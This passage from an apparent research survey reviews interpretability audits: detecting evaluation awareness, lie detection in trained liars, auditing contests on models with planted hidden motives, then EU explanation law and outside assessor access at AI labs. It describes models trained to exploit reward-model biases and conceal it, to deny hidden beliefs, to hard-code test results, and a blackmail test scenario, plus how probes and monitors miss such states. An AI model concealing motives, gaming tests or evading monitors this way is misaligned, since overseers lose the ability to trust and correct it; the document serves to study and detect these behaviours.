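The obvious labels also fail for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Labeling every benchmark question as a test and every message from a real user as real use can mislabel both, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and some real users try jailbreaks on a chatbot to see what happens. Asking the model whether it is being tested changes its input, and its written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test.

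Researchers therefore use two substitutes. They can change the conditions so that the state should become more or less likely, then check whether the readings change accordingly. They can also train a model organism, a model in which they have deliberately planted a hidden property. Both methods have produced results on evaluation awareness that at first seem hard to reconcile.

### Changing what the model should recognise

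Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions for Claude Opus 4.6 and used a natural language autoencoder to describe its activations at 50 random tokens from the response in each transcript. A second model graded whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware of being tested if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

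To estimate false alarms, they ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The procedure flagged two transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. They then looked for evaluations with a rate above 5% and found 10 out of 16. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. A rate just above 5% is weak evidence, though, because two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1% to about 14%.

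The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. The researchers computed a vector from two matched prompts, one of which stated that the model was being tested, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations at every layer. Adding it raised the readings and subtracting it lowered them on all six evaluations they tried, including two knowledge tests on which the model wrote nothing about being tested. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real use. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted to know which version they had. The readings were lower or unchanged on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

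None of this makes the readings calibrated. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model recognised a fifth of the tests, and the rule about 50 tokens is arbitrary, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. If each description has an independent chance $q$ of a false alarm, the chance for a whole transcript is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

which is 5% when $q$ is 0.1% and 39% when $q$ is 1%. With 200 tokens instead of 50, the first of those figures would be 18%. Readings can be compared across evaluations only if the procedure stays the same.

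The readings were clearly too low on one evaluation, in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the testers watch for blackmail. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing in its text more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. Sampling explains some of the gap, because 50 random tokens miss a remark that takes up 1% of a long response about 60% of the time. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not refer to a test either, and the researchers can't explain why. This was also the only evaluation on which the model's text confirmed awareness of testing in more than 5% of transcripts, so the autoencoder did worst on the evaluation with the most evidence to check it against.

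Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test might work as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because a follow-up question depends on the model being honest and, they speculate, lets the model combine clues that it had not combined while answering. Šekrst and Geld's objection that a state encoding "this prompt looks artificial" would pass all the same checks also still stands.

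### A correct trend with wrong readings

A tool can follow a trend correctly and still be nearly useless on a single transcript. For example, a tool might flag 20% of the transcripts in which a model recognised that it was being tested and 10% of the rest. If a change of conditions raises the true rate of recognition from 10% to 90%, the share of flagged transcripts rises from 11% to 19%. But when the true rate is 10%, a flag raises the chance that the model recognised the test only from 10% to 18%.

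In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe direction for each of six open models from 16 pairs of short prompts. The prompts told the model that it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the direction separated real conversations from items in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers, it did worse than guessing.

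They also had a judge model grade 3,000 responses from each model for signs that it knew it was being evaluated. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses showed none. The correlation between the probe's score and the grade across prompts stayed between -0.19 and 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. Adding the probe direction to the activations still made models express more awareness of being evaluated, raising the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

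Steering along the same direction could therefore make a model more likely to talk about tests, even if the direction doesn't indicate which prompts would make it do so without steering. This is a problem for auditors, because researchers often cite successful steering as evidence that a direction's label is correct. Heidari and colleagues' result is also hard to interpret because a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would lower the correlation even if the probe were right. To distinguish this from a bad probe, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests.

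### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues tried to make such a record. They trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to put a section sign, §, in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to write nothing else about it. The training used about 164,000 fictional documents, which they generated, describing a company whose "X100" models all behave this way. The Qwen model learned to do this but also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested, so they had another model edit that discussion out of the reasoning and trained the Qwen model to prefer the edited versions.

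There is decent evidence that the sign tracks the organism's recognition that it is being evaluated. With a prompt that identified it as an X100 model, the organism marked 99.7% of the questions in a general-knowledge exam. When the prompt added that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%. On a set of harmful requests, telling the organism it was being evaluated raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. The sign also tended to appear on prompts where the original model would have said it was looking at a test question (rank correlation 0.42).

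The researchers then tested whether existing tools could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tried ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the output of the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. They built every tool on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each tool, using activations from just before the model began to reason.

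| Source of the prompts | Best probe | Best lens score | Best oracle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for evaluation awareness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers, another dataset for evaluation awareness | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These scores, though modest, overstate how well the tools work. Every prompt in the puzzle set begins with one of two words, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, so a tool could do well there by detecting the word. Without the puzzles, the medians of the other three rows drop to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. The columns also show the best of many candidates, and candidates picked this way usually do worse on new data. For the oracle, the researchers chose the question with the best median on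 these same four sets. When they chose from the same questions for a copy without the oracle's training, it reached 0.58, so the training added at most a little.

They also tested the probe recipe that Heidari and colleagues used. Its median was 0.49, no better than guessing. But when used as a steering vector, it raised the rate of signs on harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering in the opposite direction cut the rate on real conversations from 15% to 1%. Again, a direction could steer the model without giving an accurate reading, this time with a record of what the model did on each prompt.

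### How much the artificial model shows

The organism used the sign mostly on exam-style questions and much less on safety tests. It was slightly less likely to use the sign on prompts where the original model would have suspected that someone was probing its intentions. In simulated tasks where it acted as an agent with tools, it hardly ever used the sign, even when the prompt stated that the task was an evaluation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether interpretability tools can detect that a model has recognized a staged scenario such as the blackmail test, which is the kind of recognition that most worries safety testers.

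Donnelly and colleagues also trained only one model organism, using one method. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a 2026 comparison, reports that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on its training method. Suppressing talk of tests may have changed how the model stores its recognition of them, and another method might make that recognition easier or harder to find.

Timing is another complication. The best readings came from before the model started to reason, but it might recognise a test only halfway through its reasoning. If so, a tool that found no recognition at the start would be right. However, readings taken later in the reasoning were generally no better, and the probes fell to near chance on two of the four sets.

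In other respects the test was easy. The cues were conspicuous, and the organism gave a prompt much the same mark each time the researchers sampled it. Something the model computes from the prompt must therefore largely determine whether the sign appears, and a probe trained on the signs themselves would probably find it. But an auditor of a real model has no signs to train on. Although the training was artificial, the negative result is a fair warning about using probes, lenses and oracles to judge individual conversations.

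This finding does not contradict the results on Opus 4.6, which compared rates across groups of transcripts and came from a natural language autoencoder, a method Donnelly and colleagues did not test. Running an autoencoder on the organism would be the obvious way to bring the two methods together.

A tool that passed would still not show how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In a post about how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how a task is tested or graded, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This was unexpected, since one would guess that a model behaves better when it knows it is being watched. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for ranking them. But a reading that a model recognised a test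 does not by itself indicate whether the test made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Whether a trained liar is lying

Lie detectors also lack a ground truth to check their readings against. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers models that lie because a prompt told them to and models that researchers trained to lie. The detectors they tested performed close to chance in many settings. According to Denamganaï, the benchmark covers seven kinds of lie, and every detector failed most when the transcript alone could not show that the model was lying.

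Lie detectors may have failed on some models because those models were not lying. To lie is to state something false while believing it to be false. A model retrained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex without representing them as false. A detector that finds no lie would then be correct but would be scored as wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, surveys seven published families of trained models and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

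They trained 13 models of their own that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Some of these believed that the user was a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, such a model used the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The translation tests the belief on a task that the training did not cover. On such tasks, the models acted on the belief 60% of the time in one version of Qwen and 78% in a newer one. The comparable Liars' Bench model, trained to believe that its user was male, did so 49% of the time.

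The researchers then compared detectors on lies that came from prompts and from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
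| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations at the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Chances of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The collapse in the first row is partly due to the probe's threshold. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary chat, and that threshold was wrong for the trained models. A threshold problem also affected an earlier study, which reported that a probe of this kind caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated that result, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%.

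A judge model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the model's hidden belief. They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states requires first detecting the lie by some method. A verified test set therefore contains only lies that some method can catch.

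Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might still be useful in an audit as one source of evidence among several. The detectors are far from accurate enough to support high-confidence claims about beliefs, such as 95% certainty that a model does not have a particular goal. A safety argument that relied on such a claim would need a much better detector.

### Auditing contests

An auditor can use unreliable readings if they lead to something the auditor can confirm by other means. Researchers therefore also judge tools by giving them to an AI agent, along with a model that has a planted secret, and counting how often the agent finds the secret.

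Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a contest on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Some of its training documents described an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was a bias toward recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. An agent won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in its reward model.

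Agents that could only talk to the model and use a natural language autoencoder sometimes won, whereas earlier wins had depended on searching the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders, trained on the same generic text as the language autoencoder, did not reliably help in any setup. The language autoencoder did not help agents that could search only the early training data. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The language autoencoder also did not help agents uncover many more of the individual habits. It mainly helped them connect a habit, such as adding chocolate, to the motive behind it.

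Those wins do not prove that the descriptions were true of the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held the Oxford documents. It could have recalled them when it met a suspicious recipe, whether or not the activation encoded anything about reward models. Denamganaï reads the findings of Li and colleagues as evidence that verbalisers often report their own knowledge. The source of the hint may not matter to an auditor looking for the motive, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment.

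*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russian interests. The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. The investigating agent, a small Claude model, made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

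With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they used only the target model's text. Each used an auxiliary model to write varied prompts for one trick. One trick gave the target raw text to continue, with no chat format, and reached 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's next message and reached 53.2%. A third supplied the opening words of the target's reply and reached 51.6%. Without the auxiliary model, the same tricks did no better than ordinary chat.

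The white-box tools, which read or edit activations, included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
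| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

A tool can lower the score by distracting the agent. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, the agent followed these up, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Agents also failed to use good leads. In models that cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, sparse autoencoders found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

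Access to activations helped the agent in some cases. One set of models argued selectively against AI regulation. For the version trained on documents with weaker concealment, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But forcing the model's opening words, and using an auxiliary model to vary them, revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs without access to activations.

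Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their targets are narrow retrainings of a single base model. Narrow retraining tends to leave visible traces, so a behaviour that emerged gradually in a real model might be harder to find. They did not test the natural language autoencoder or the Jacobian lens, which appeared later. The ranking of tools could change, and it also depends on the agent's skill. Still, any newer white-box tool now has to outperform a simple procedure for asking better questions.

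### Whether the gain is only better questioning

If a few well-chosen prompts could have revealed the secret in contests like these, a white-box tool may have helped only by suggesting what to ask. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built *Pando* to control for this. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, for instance about buying a car, by a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten named facts, such as the car's colour or horsepower. Some copies learned to explain their true rule when asked, others learned to give a false explanation citing entirely different facts, and a third set learned no explanation.

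An agent saw ten decisions made by a copy, sometimes with a tool's output for the same ten, and had to predict the copy's other decisions. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two points.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
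| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself truthfully. When it did not, the only tools that helped reliably were two white-box methods, gradients and relevance patching. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in each input would shift the answer's score, and relevance patching refines the same idea.

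The reason fits the distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses. Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's importance scores for the facts depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but about 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which fact it was. In effect, the lens detected that the prompt, which the agent could already read, mentioned horsepower.

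Even the successful tools added only three to five points. A simple program with no access to the model's internals did nearly as well, reaching 78.5% on the models with false explanations, against 78.7% for relevance patching. It guessed decision rules that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. However, it was told the form of the rules, which an auditor of a real model would not know. A coding agent assigned to improve the tools gained another point or two after 78 attempts over about 25 hours.

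Real models do not decide by four-fact rules, and a model with two billion weights is tiny by current standards. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in such a simple setting are more worrying, because tools that fail there are unlikely to work on harder cases. That seems right for detecting which inputs a decision depends on, but it is less clear for detecting a hidden plan or a suspicion of being tested, which may leave traces quite different from those of a rule about cars.

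### When internal access adds information

All of these results fit Denamganaï's principle that reading activations along with the transcript helps only on questions that the transcript leaves open. Zhong and colleagues put a number on the possible gain. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new input, $Y$ the model's answer to it and $W$ the output of the internal tool. For the best possible predictor,

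$$0 \le \text{Acc}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where Acc is the highest accuracy anyone could reach with that information, and $I$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer once everything else is known. If the tool only repeats what the transcript already settles, $I$ is zero and so is the gain. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer, the gain is at most five percentage points.

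In the hiring example, an internal reading could help determine whether the alumni line had its effect through race or prestige. It could also recover facts that training planted in a model's weights and no prompt mentions. Activation oracles have recovered some of these facts, which Denamganaï regards as evidence that such tools can recover information that isn't in the transcript.

The principle assumes a perfect reader, and real readers overlook things. In the tests on hospital letters, for instance, the monitor never saw the letter that contained the hidden instructions, though careful reading of the whole transcript could have found them. An internal tool may still be useful here because it takes less work than careful reading or points to the right passage. Running the same monitor with and without the tool measures this gain in convenience. Denamganaï describes a study by Parrack and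 colleagues that did this for deception probes. The improvement was weak, and on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to tell whether the model was deceiving, the probe made the monitor worse.

The principle identifies where internal access can help, but it does not guarantee that any current tool will. On Liars' Bench, detectors did worst on the lies that cannot be identified from a transcript. Any tool needs testing on such cases, which are hard to construct because the true state has to be known from another source.

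Denamganaï proposes a test in which researchers steer the model while it processes a finished transcript, once toward a persona and once away from it. The text would be identical in both runs, so a monitor that read only the text could do no better than chance at telling them apart, and any monitor that did better would have to be using the activations. The researchers would still have to confirm independently that steering had produced the intended state, for example by judging what the model went on to write. They would also have to check that the steered activations stayed within the range the monitor had been trained to read.

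## What laws and technical standards require

A rejected job applicant in Europe can demand an explanation from a company that used an AI system in the decision. The laws that give this right describe what the applicant must be able to understand, but they do not mention activations, and they leave the company to work out how its system reached the decision. Voluntary standards add detail, but the main ones on explainability contain no test of whether an explanation is true. Outsiders can look inside the most advanced models only on terms that the developers accept.

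### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants. The company that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. For a hiring tool, these are the vendor and the employer.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the vendor to make the system transparent enough for the employer to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The vendor's instructions must give the accuracy that the employer can expect and the metrics behind that figure. They must also describe, "where applicable", any technical capability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The Article therefore requires an accuracy figure for the system's decisions but not for its explanations. The words "where applicable"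 also seem to allow a vendor whose system has no explanation feature to omit this description.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this duty matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on record keeping and accuracy.

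Under Article 14, overseers should take into account "the interpretation tools and methods available." A probe could be such a tool, but so could a chart showing which lines of a résumé mattered most. Oversight must also match the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could therefore argue that an agent with wide powers needs internal monitoring, although the text does not require it.

The applicant's own right to an explanation comes from the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An employer might write that the software ranked the application below a cut-off, mainly for lack of experience, and that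 a recruiter accepted the ranking. The Article does not specify how the employer should establish that experience was the real reason. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

### When these duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

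| Provision | Date of application after the amendment |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, on the face of the text |

The last row is open to dispute. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the amendment postponed only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in the ninth. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists. An employer could answer that one of the postponed sections contains the rule that makes a system high-risk, so no system yet falls under Article 86.

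The employer seems to have the stronger case because of a separate transitional rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. For systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act binds operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this rule exempts every hiring system now in use from Article 86 for the time being.

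The same rule could exempt some systems for much longer. According to the amending regulation's preamble, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling that type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same (Council of the EU, 2026). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that often replaces the language model inside its product would probably lose the exemption sooner than one that keeps the same model, though the preamble does not define a significant change.

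### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with significant effects on them is based solely on automated processing (Article 15(1)(h)). Article 86 of the AI Act is wider in one respect, because it also covers decisions in which a human relies on the system's output. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

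The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what the GDPR right includes. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

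An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK needed the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that a national court could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

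An employer could produce such a statement without access to activations by running the résumé again with the alumni line removed. Handing over the activations would fail for the same reason as handing over the formula.

The words "actually applied" matter more for internal measurement, because a plausible account falls short if it does not describe the real process. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why its account differed from the assessment the phone company used. A hiring company that passes on a model's written reasoning could unknowingly make a similar mistake, since that reasoning may leave out what caused the answer.

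Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its methods were trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also gives authorities the power to obtain all information necessary for their tasks. An authority could conceivably use that power to demand internal readings, or the records needed to take them, but the case concerned a credit score and did not test this.

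The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendment took effect.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for the decision, who is responsible, what data the system used, and what the organisation did about fairness, safety and wider impact. It advises organisations to use opaque models only after weighing the risks, and to add separate tools that help explain them. Some of these tools are simpler models that imitate the original, and Rudin and Mittelstadt warn against treating them as true accounts of it.

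The guidance is not a statutory code, so it is not legally binding, though the law it interprets is. It includes no way to measure whether an explanation is accurate. It also predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions.

### Technical standards

Three voluntary documents define explainability or transparency in more detail than the laws do. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) comes from the two main international standards bodies. IEEE 7001 (2021) is an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips and colleagues, comes from NIST, the American government's measurement institute. European standards bodies are also writing harmonised standards to accompany the AI Act.

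| Document | What it defines | Test | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | What different groups want from explanations, and methods that can provide it | None | No |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, investigators and other groups | Whether a system has what a level requires | No, unless a contract or rule adopts it |
| NIST's four principles | Properties that an explainable system should have | None | No |
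| European harmonised standards | How to meet the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the final texts | No, but following them brings a legal advantage |

IEEE 7001 comes closest to a test of transparency. For a system's users, level 1 requires information about how the system works, with example scenarios. Level 3 requires a function that briefly explains the system's latest action on request, and level 4 requires a function that explains what the system would do in a hypothetical situation. An assessor can check whether these functions exist. The standard's definition of transparency calls for honest information about causes, but the levels provide no way to check whether an explanation is honest. A language model that invents a fluent reason for each action could therefore appear to reach level 3.

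NIST's document addresses this problem with four principles. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits it was designed for. Phillips and colleagues call the third principle explanation accuracy and separate it from decision accuracy, so a system can make a correct decision for reasons other than those it gives. Explanation accuracy is close to what interpretability researchers call faithfulness, but the document sets no threshold for it. The document also notes that a detailed explanation may be accurate and still useless to its audience. The Court of Justice likewise found a full description of the steps insufficient.

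TS 6254 gives guidance on choosing among methods. ISO's vocabulary of AI terms defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. A company could use the guidance to choose a method and still have no agreed way to show that the factors the method identified were the important ones.

The harmonised standards could have more legal effect than the others. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following them meets the matching legal duties (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may prove compliance in another way, but few would choose to. As of July 2026, the EU had not yet published them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the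 high-risk rules, and the Council's preamble lists it first among the delays that made the original date unworkable. If a harmonised standard on transparency or oversight required evidence from inside a model, providers would have a strong reason to produce it, even though the Act never mentions activations.

### A legal explanation and a reading of activations

The explanation that the Court of Justice had in mind compares two inputs. Let $x$ be the résumé and $x'$ the same résumé with one fact changed. The applicant can then learn

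$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = P(\text{Yes}\mid x') - P(\text{Yes}\mid x)$$

Researchers who edit activations leave the résumé alone and change an internal state $h$ to $\tilde h$:

$$\Delta_{\text{state}} = P(\text{Yes}\mid x,\,do(h:=\tilde h)) - P(\text{Yes}\mid x)$$

In the invented example, neutralising the encoded race raised an applicant's chance of a Yes from 31% to 58%, so the second difference is 27 points. Suppose that removing the alumni line would raise the chance to 55%, so the first difference is 24 points. The employer can state the 24-point difference in a letter, and the applicant can act on it without knowing what an activation is. One expert must produce the 27-point figure and another must check it.

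For most applicants the first number is the better explanation, but the second matters in a discrimination dispute. The GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as racial origin, so whether the model used race can affect whether the decision was lawful. An internal test could provide evidence of whether it did, while the letter to the applicant stays in plain language. A court would still need assurance that the edit had not changed the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

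Article 86 and the GDPR both put the duty to explain a decision on the organisation responsible for it, but that organisation often can't measure the model's internal states. An employer that rents a language model can change the résumé it submits to the model, but can't read or change the model's activations. The vendor may also rent the model, from a developer that keeps the weights. Article 13 requires the vendor to give the employer information that helps it interpret outputs, but doesn't oblige anyone further up the chain to run internal tests on a particular applicant's case.

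The two kinds of explanation therefore differ widely, and better instruments would remove only part of the difference. Even a perfectly accurate list of features would not be the concise account the Court requires. But the legal explanation has to describe what actually happened, and for some decisions only an internal test can check whether it does.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

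In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside researchers work inside the company under contracts that also govern what the researchers may publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had admitted six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

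Anthropic's employees may speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally seek internal approval to share these details when the need is strong enough. The architecture exception could matter for interpretability, since someone who reads activations needs to know which part of the network they come from.

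Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the content. Infobae describes three tiers of rights for evaluators. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, while organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

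OpenAI followed on 16 November by making a safety agreement with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on each assessor's needs. Much of the detail comes from announcements that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
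| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
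| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI affects what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

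Critics objected that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

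More access would not solve everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers had a total of six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

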